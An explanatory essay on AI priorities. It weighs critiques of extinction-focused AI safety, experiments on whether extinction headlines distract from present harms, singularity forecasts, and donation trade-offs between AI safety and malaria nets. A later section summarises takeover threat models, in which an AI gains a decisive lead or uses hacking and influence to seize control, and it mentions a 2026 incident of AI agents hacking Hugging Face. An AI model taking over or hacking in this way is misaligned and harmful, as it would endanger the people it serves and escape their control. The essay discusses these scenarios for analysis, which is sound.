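The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres make a related criticism of the AI industry. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Extropians were early and very optimistic transhumanists, singularitarians expect a singularity and want to help make it a good one, and cosmists look forward to intelligence spreading through space. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their paper as an explanation of why companies invest heavily in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work. The paper's subtitle links this goal to eugenics and the promise of utopia.

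If these critics are right, the people who promise paradise from superintelligence and the people who warn of extinction share a set of ideas, and both groups treat a machine that nobody has built as the most important thing about AI. Everyone else must then argue about that machine instead of biased software or the working conditions of people who label data.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, calls the bundle a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. Globaia, which summarises the paper, notes that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views in the bundle, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The label is much more useful for tracing who influenced whom than for judging whether AI is dangerous, because a belief with disreputable origins can still be true, and because the label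 groups people who want superintelligence quickly with people who would like to stop it.

Many people make the complaint about attention without using the label. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports a warning from the House of Lords that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. Thorstad says that people who worry about extinction have taken over the term "AI safety", so someone who hears that money is going to safety may not realise how little goes to other dangers, such as military uses of AI.

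Loi and colleagues make the most careful version of the case. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but that when people treat superintelligence as inevitable, they stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them, and ask only how to align the system that is coming. That question also suits AI companies. Worrying about extinction costs them nothing, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone, whereas rules on discrimination, working conditions or water use would cost them money now.

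This fits companies that pay for safety research and oppose regulation, but not people who conclude from the danger that governments should delay or forbid superintelligence. Such a policy would cost the companies far more than a rule about water. A forecast also need not be fatalistic. Chalmers, for example, allows in his argument for superintelligence that people might decide not to build it.

As evidence of influence, they describe a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism. The fellowship placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that funders interested in existential risk gained access to an important senator, but not what the adviser recommended or whether the Senate would otherwise have done more about present harms.

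To show that concern about extinction has drawn effort away from discrimination by AI, critics have to show how much effort discrimination would have received otherwise. Suppose a ministry has three officials working on discrimination. The government, fearing extinction, then pays for ten AI officials, eight for superintelligence and two for discrimination. Concern about extinction has drawn one official away from discrimination. But if the ministry had started with only one official on discrimination, the same concern would have doubled that number. Discrimination ends up with a fifth of the staff in both cases, so critics can't rely on that share alone.

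A different reply is that the two kinds of work overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a society divided by disinformation may cope badly with a pandemic. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy, which leads to failures of cooperation and finally to an inability to deal with threats to humanity. They suspect that longtermists overlook this chain because it is harder to model than a misaligned machine, though they admit this needs research. Anyone persuaded by such chains has a longtermist reason to regulate present AI. Crary would probably find it the wrong reason, since it treats the victims of discrimination as important because of what might happen to other people.

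### Three experiments with headlines

One part of the complaint about attention is easy to test. If stories about extinction distract people, those who read them should worry less about the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

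Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all read alike. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

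The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. A negative effect would support the complaint about distraction. The adjusted P value is corrected for the large number of comparisons, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

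| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | first | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
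| Their impact | third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes went in the direction critics predict, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The result of −0.42 deserves some attention because it only just missed the usual threshold. Based on the unadjusted figures, the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That range allows for a small distraction, but not one as large as the second experiment suggested. The comparison is imperfect because people in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

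The experiments were also narrow. Five headlines are very different from years of news coverage, and people who take surveys on Prolific may not resemble the public. Participants also rated the dangers separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. A participant could rate both dangers nine out of ten but, given one hour to write to her representative, still spend it on extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi studied what members of the public think, while critics such as Loi and colleagues focus mainly on what institutions do. A minister may worry about bias as much as ever and still give this year's only slot for AI legislation to superintelligence. A foundation can move its grants without any change in public opinion, and a young researcher can choose the field with more jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It argues that the experiments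 count against a simple story in which talk of existential risk distracts individuals, but leave open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented social and environmental harms in a "visibility gap". To test for an effect on institutions, researchers would have to compare budgets, laws and staff with what they would have been without the talk of extinction.

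### If a singularity is near

The preference for addressing known harms depends most on a singularity being remote. At $5,000 a life, $1 million spent on malaria nets saves 200 people. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would prevent one AI catastrophe in a hundred, so $1 million would prevent one in 100,000. If the catastrophe came soon and killed all eight billion people now alive, that $1 million would save 80 of them in expectation at a risk of 0.1 per cent and 800 at a risk of 1 per cent. It would match nets at a risk of 0.25 per cent. If the catastrophe could come only in the 22nd century, safety spending would save almost nobody now living. But even if a singularity is near, safety research may not be able to reduce the danger. If the research achieves a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume, the risk must exceed 2.5 per cent for safety spending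 to save more people than nets.

If the singularity were near, people who suffer now would still have a claim to help, but that claim would no longer favour bed nets over AI safety so clearly, because AI would also endanger everyone with malaria. Popper's ban on sacrificing the living for a glorious future would matter more, since somebody might soon be able to attempt such a sacrifice. Singer hoped that education would prepare humanity for the decisive moment, but there would be too little time for that.

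The objection from injustice doesn't depend on when the singularity happens. A country that owes compensation to flooded islanders owes it whether superintelligence arrives in five years or five hundred. If anything, a near singularity makes the debt more urgent, because whoever controls the new machines might become powerful enough to ignore anyone they owe.

Critics could no longer say that superintelligence is a fantasy that serves the companies, but they could still object that attention is limited, because the ministry would have only so many officials. The harms AI does now would probably grow as more capable systems spread. If officials had only a few years, they would have to choose more often between addressing those harms and preparing for superintelligence, unless the government hired more of them.

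## How much the choice of priorities depends on the hypothesis

A donor's choice between malaria nets and AI safety depends partly on when a singularity will come, and forecasts range from next year to the next century. It also depends on how dangerous a singularity would be, how much of that danger the donation would remove, and whether people who don't yet exist matter morally. Some of these are even more uncertain than the date.

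### Dates for different events

Kurzweil expects AI to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to arrive around 2045. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in 2025, *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. Most of the scenario's writers thought a somewhat later date more likely. Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his median date for "transformative AI" is 2038, meaning he thinks it about as likely to come before then as after.

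Surveys give later dates. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | superintelligence (in a scenario) | end of 2027 |
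| Kurzweil | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, with science moving at least twice as fast | 2038 (median) |
| Kurzweil | people extend their minds millions-fold by merging with AI | about 2045 |
| AI Impacts survey | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (50% chance) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if by 2100) |
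| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | 2050 (median, if by 2100) |
| AI Impacts survey | machines could take over every occupation | 2116 (50% chance) |

The two AI Impacts dates depend heavily on how the questions were worded. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably fill every occupation too, yet the survey's date for automating every occupation is 69 years later. Both questions also included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science, so the dates don't account for wars.

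The Forecasting Research Institute's median dates assume that AI of this kind will exist by 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. The experts' median of 2050 therefore corresponds to roughly a 40 per cent chance by that year, whereas Ord's 2038 is an unconditional 50 per cent chance. Kurzweil gives single dates without probabilities.

Some forecasts are about what AI can do, and others are about its effects on the world, which may come much later. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. He thinks it might need from six months to 20 years, depending on the occupation, to perform like an experienced professional.

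Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, notes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that new models have reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts predicted, though the experts came closer. But people who underestimated how quickly AI would reach benchmarks may not have underestimated how quickly it will be able to do every job.

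None of these dates is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one, yet his median date is only 12 years away. A person can therefore doubt the explosion and still expect AI to transform the world within her lifetime.

### What $1 million must achieve

GiveWell recommends charities based on how much good they do per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life at between $3,500 and $5,500, depending on the charity, for grants made from 2022 to 2024. At those prices, $1 million saves between 180 and 290 people, so 200 is a reasonable round figure.

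About 8.2 billion people are alive. If only they count, spending $1 million on safety does as much good as saving 200 lives when it lowers the chance of extinction by

200 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 2.4 in 100 million.

The next million dollars given to health charities may save fewer people than the last. GiveWell now funds programmes that are six times as cost-effective as its benchmark, where it used to require eight times (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Coefficient Giving accepts health programmes that save a year of healthy life for $100 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). If saving a child adds 60 healthy years, saving a life at that rate costs $6,000, and the break-even reduction in extinction risk falls to about 2 in 100 million.

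To find out whether safety spending achieves this, the donor has to multiply three quantities:

reduction in risk = P × d × f

P is the probability that a singularity comes within the lifetime of people now alive, d is the chance that, without her money, it would kill everyone, and f is the fraction of that danger that her money removes. With d set at 10 per cent, the table shows the expected number of living people saved by $1 million of safety spending.

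| Fraction of the danger that $1 million removes | P = 10% | P = 50% | P = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 820 | 4,100 | 7,380 |
| 1 in 1 million | 82 | 410 | 738 |
| 1 in 10 million | 8 | 41 | 74 |

The top row uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, which makes safety spending better than nets if the chance of a singularity is above 2.4 per cent. Hardly any of the forecasters above would put it that low. In the bottom row, nets are better even if a singularity is certain. The choice depends on the forecast only in the middle row, where the break-even probability is 24 per cent.

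The date has a smaller effect until it is very distant. Suppose that people now alive have anywhere from 0 to 80 years left, with every length equally common. They would lose an average of 40 years each if extinction happened today, about 29 if it happened in 2038, and about 20 if it happened in 2050. Replacing Ord's date (2038) with the experts' (2050) therefore reduces their average loss by about a third. If the date is 2116, they would lose almost nothing.

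Future people change the answer far more. If 10^14 people are still to come, the lowest figure that Greaves and MacAskill use, every number in the table is about 12,000 times as large, and safety beats nets even in the bottom row. But if extinction risk stays at 20 per cent per century, only about 40 billion more people can be expected, and the numbers are merely six times as large. In the bottom row, nets would then still win at a 10 per cent probability of a singularity and narrowly lose at 50 per cent. (This leaves out the long-run effects of saving children from malaria, who may have descendants too.)

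For anyone who counts future people, the result depends most on how many there will be. For everyone else, it depends most on the effect of the money, which changes the result a hundredfold in the table. Raising P from 10 to 90 per cent changes it ninefold, and the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities varies by a factor of only 1.6.

The effect of the money is also the least known input, since nobody can test an AI safety grant in a trial the way researchers have tested bed nets. The estimate of one in 100,000 might be too high, because Greaves and MacAskill were describing a billion dollars well spent, and one foundation now expects to spend that much in a year. If the best projects are already funded, another million will achieve less than the average million before it.

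A grant could even increase the danger. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 through their foundation. OpenAI said at the time that it had a strong focus on safety, but it has since become one of the companies racing to build the most capable systems. The grant may have made OpenAI more careful, or it may have helped to start the race, and there is no agreed way to find out which effect was larger.

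### What follows from doubting the explosion

Thorstad draws several practical conclusions from his doubts about the singularity hypothesis. Some concern people who expect a good outcome. A person who hopes to be uploaded can pay a company to freeze her body or preserve her brain, but the longer she must wait, the more likely it is that the method will fail or the company will go bankrupt. If no singularity is near, she has less reason to pay. Governments also have less reason to hurry with "windfall clauses", agreements by AI companies to share any enormous profits, though Thorstad thinks the idea is still important.

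His main conclusion is about extinction. In the argument Bostrom and Yudkowsky made famous, an intelligence explosion gives one system such a lead that it can take over the world before anyone can respond. Its goals probably differ from ours, so humanity may not survive. Without the explosion, the system might not have the lead or the powers that the argument depends on.

Thorstad does not conclude that AI is safe. He praises recent attempts to show that it could be catastrophic without an explosion, such as Joe Carlsmith's, which relies on more ordinary abilities like hacking, making money and influencing people. But he says that such arguments face three difficulties:

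- If AI improves slowly, rival systems have time to appear and people have time to react, so a takeover by one system is less likely.
- If AI is less powerful, it may be unable to kill everyone. Even a deliberate attempt to do so with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fail.
- If the danger is distant, research on today's systems may be useless by the time it comes. Later generations will also know more and may be richer.

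The second difficulty is the most serious. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, which shows that AI systems can do coordinated damage without being superintelligent. But ending humanity is far harder than hacking a company, and anyone who thinks AI could do it has to explain how.

The third is weaker than it looks, because AI could improve slowly and still become dangerous soon. If Ord's median date is right, there is an even chance of dangerous systems within 12 years, with or without an intelligence explosion. Research done now could still be relevant then, and negotiators may need most of that time to agree a treaty. Slow improvement has its own dangers. Companies could give AI systems control of more and more of the economy without any single step seeming reckless.

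Harris similarly argues that doubts about the singularity weaken longtermism only to the extent that its concern about AI comes from the argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Longtermists have other causes, including preventing pandemics, which could threaten humanity even if machines never surpassed people.

These causes still depend partly on the hypothesis. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, preparing for pandemics does vastly more good than providing bed nets if the future is enormous, but slightly less if only 10^14 people are still to come. A singularity would make the larger future more likely. Someone who rejects the singularity can still consider pandemic preparedness a good longtermist cause, but should usually expect it to have a smaller advantage over helping people now.

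### Splitting money between worldviews

A donor who is unsure about these questions could still calculate the expected number of lives each option saves and give her whole budget to the option with the highest total. Her choice could then depend entirely on a view she thinks is probably false. Suppose she gives the impersonal view a 10 per cent chance of being right and the view that only living people count a 90 per cent chance. In the table's least favourable case, $1 million of safety spending saves eight living people. With 10^14 future people, it also adds 100,000 future lives if the impersonal view is right. Weighted at 10 per cent, those come to 10,000 lives, fifty times as many as nets save.

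"Worldview diversification" is a way to avoid this. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, set it out in 2016. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that lead to similar priorities. A funder divides its money among the worldviews it finds plausible and spends each share as well as possible by that worldview's standards.

For a large funder, part of the case for splitting the budget doesn't depend on moral uncertainty. The best projects in any field can use only a limited amount of money, so the tenth hundred million dollars usually does less good than the first. Splitting also keeps one badly wrong estimate from misdirecting the whole budget. But nobody has a good rule for setting the size of the shares. A funder could match each share to the worldview's probability, but there is no reliable way to assign probabilities to moral views. If every worldview gets an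 equal share instead, the result depends on how finely the funder divides the worldviews. Longtermism would get half of the money as one of two worldviews, but three-quarters if the funder counted three versions of it separately.

A cause can also fit more than one worldview. In the middle row of the table, a donor who counts only living people should choose AI safety over nets if she thinks a singularity is more likely than not. A foundation could therefore fund some of its AI work from the money it sets aside for the present generation.

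A donor with $1,000 faces a different choice, because her gift is too small to use up the best opportunities in any field. She can give it all to one cause without much loss, though she may prefer to split it because she finds the case for each compelling.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving, whose money has come mostly from Tuna and Moskovitz, is the best-known funder that supports both kinds of work. It directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that more than $400 million of this went to improving the lives of people and farm animals. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and $65 million to preventing biological disasters.

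Funding for both sides grew very quickly in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to the same AI work, about six times the $168 million of 2024. It also promised $1 billion for grants that GiveWell recommends, but by 30 November it had paid for about $373 million of them, Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. He also announced a further $3.5 billion for the next two years, including $2 billion for malaria.

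The foundation tries to make the last dollar do equal good within each cause and sometimes across causes, but it does not use a fixed formula, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledges that worldviews still compete for money. This approach works reasonably well between two health programmes, since both can be measured against the standard of $100 per healthy year. Comparing an AI grant with a vaccine requires an estimate of f, so the comparison depends mostly on judgement.

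Forecasts of AI have clearly affected that judgement. In March 2026 Berger wrote that the foundation's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but within months it was on course to almost triple. The head of the AI programme gave shorter timelines as one reason and the prospect of new donors as another, but thought most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines were long. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original case for AI safety was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Critics of fanaticism object to this reasoning when the probability is tiny, but it is much easier to accept at the probabilities that most of the forecasts above imply.

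### Giving now or later

A donor must also decide when to give. In a 2019 essay that later became an academic paper, William MacAskill argued that we probably don't live at the most influential time in history, meaning the time when a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. If humanity has 10,000 centuries ahead of it, the chance that this one is the most influential is about one in 10,000 before we look at any evidence. People also keep learning, so later donors may know much better what to do. Both points favour investing the money and letting later donors decide how to use it.

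Ord replied that early centuries are not like randomly chosen ones. Humanity can die out only once, and whoever lives before that danger passes can affect everything afterwards. To justify spending now, a donor also needs this century only to be more influential than the later times when she could spend her savings, after allowing for interest, and not the most influential of all. The singularity hypothesis is one of the main reasons to think this century meets that condition, because a singularity might permanently settle who controls the future. A donor who rejects the hypothesis should give more weight to the case for saving.

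The hypothesis also affects when to help the poor. Suppose a donor can save 200 lives with $1 million now, or invest it for ten years at 5 per cent above inflation and have $1.63 million. If saving a life still costs $5,000, she could then save 326 people. But her money would save nobody if a singularity had by then made everyone rich or killed them. Waiting is better only if the chance of such a singularity is below 39 per cent. If other donors have taken the cheapest opportunities and saving a life costs $7,000 by then, the limit falls to 14 per cent.

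Coefficient Giving similarly thinks transformative AI could make the world rich enough to need less global health spending, and gives this as a secondary reason to spend sooner. Its main reason is that it expects far more money from other donors. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If that much is coming, donors will fund the cheapest ways to save lives first, and charities need time to hire people and expand.

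The money may never arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the amount depends on the value of very volatile assets, how much of that value is donated soon, and how much of the donated money goes to health and similar causes. If AI shares crashed, organisations that had expanded would have to shrink again. Help for the world's poorest people would therefore depend partly on how well AI companies do, including companies that Coefficient Giving's safety work is supposed to restrain.

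### Measures that help on either view

Some projects, most clearly pandemic preparation, are worth funding whether or not a singularity comes. Coefficient Giving's plan against engineered diseases consists of better protective equipment, buildings that are harder for germs to spread in, detection that works for any pathogen, and faster development of medical treatments. All four would also help against natural pandemics, and cleaner indoor air would prevent ordinary infections too.

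The foundation is looking for a similar overlap in its health work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the foundation's call for projects on what advanced AI will mean for people in poorer countries, with a budget of $10–30 million. The money is for research, policy and implementation rather than new AI tools. It amounts to at most 3 per cent of what the foundation expects to spend on AI safety this year.

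A project that does fairly well on both views is useful, but it may not be the best on either. A donor who is nearly certain that no singularity is coming will usually save more people with bed nets than with research on AI and poverty. The case for projects that do fairly well on both views is strongest for governments, which must act for citizens who disagree about the facts and the ethics.

For work on AI itself, Ord recommends a different kind of hedge, in which people specialise, some preparing for an early arrival and others for a late one. Projects that produce results within two years deserve extra attention, because society is least prepared for an early arrival and few people are working on it. Treaties, institutions and new research fields take much longer. They would matter more if transformative AI took until the late 2030s, but much of a researcher's ten-year effort on a treaty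 would be wasted if it arrived in 2028.
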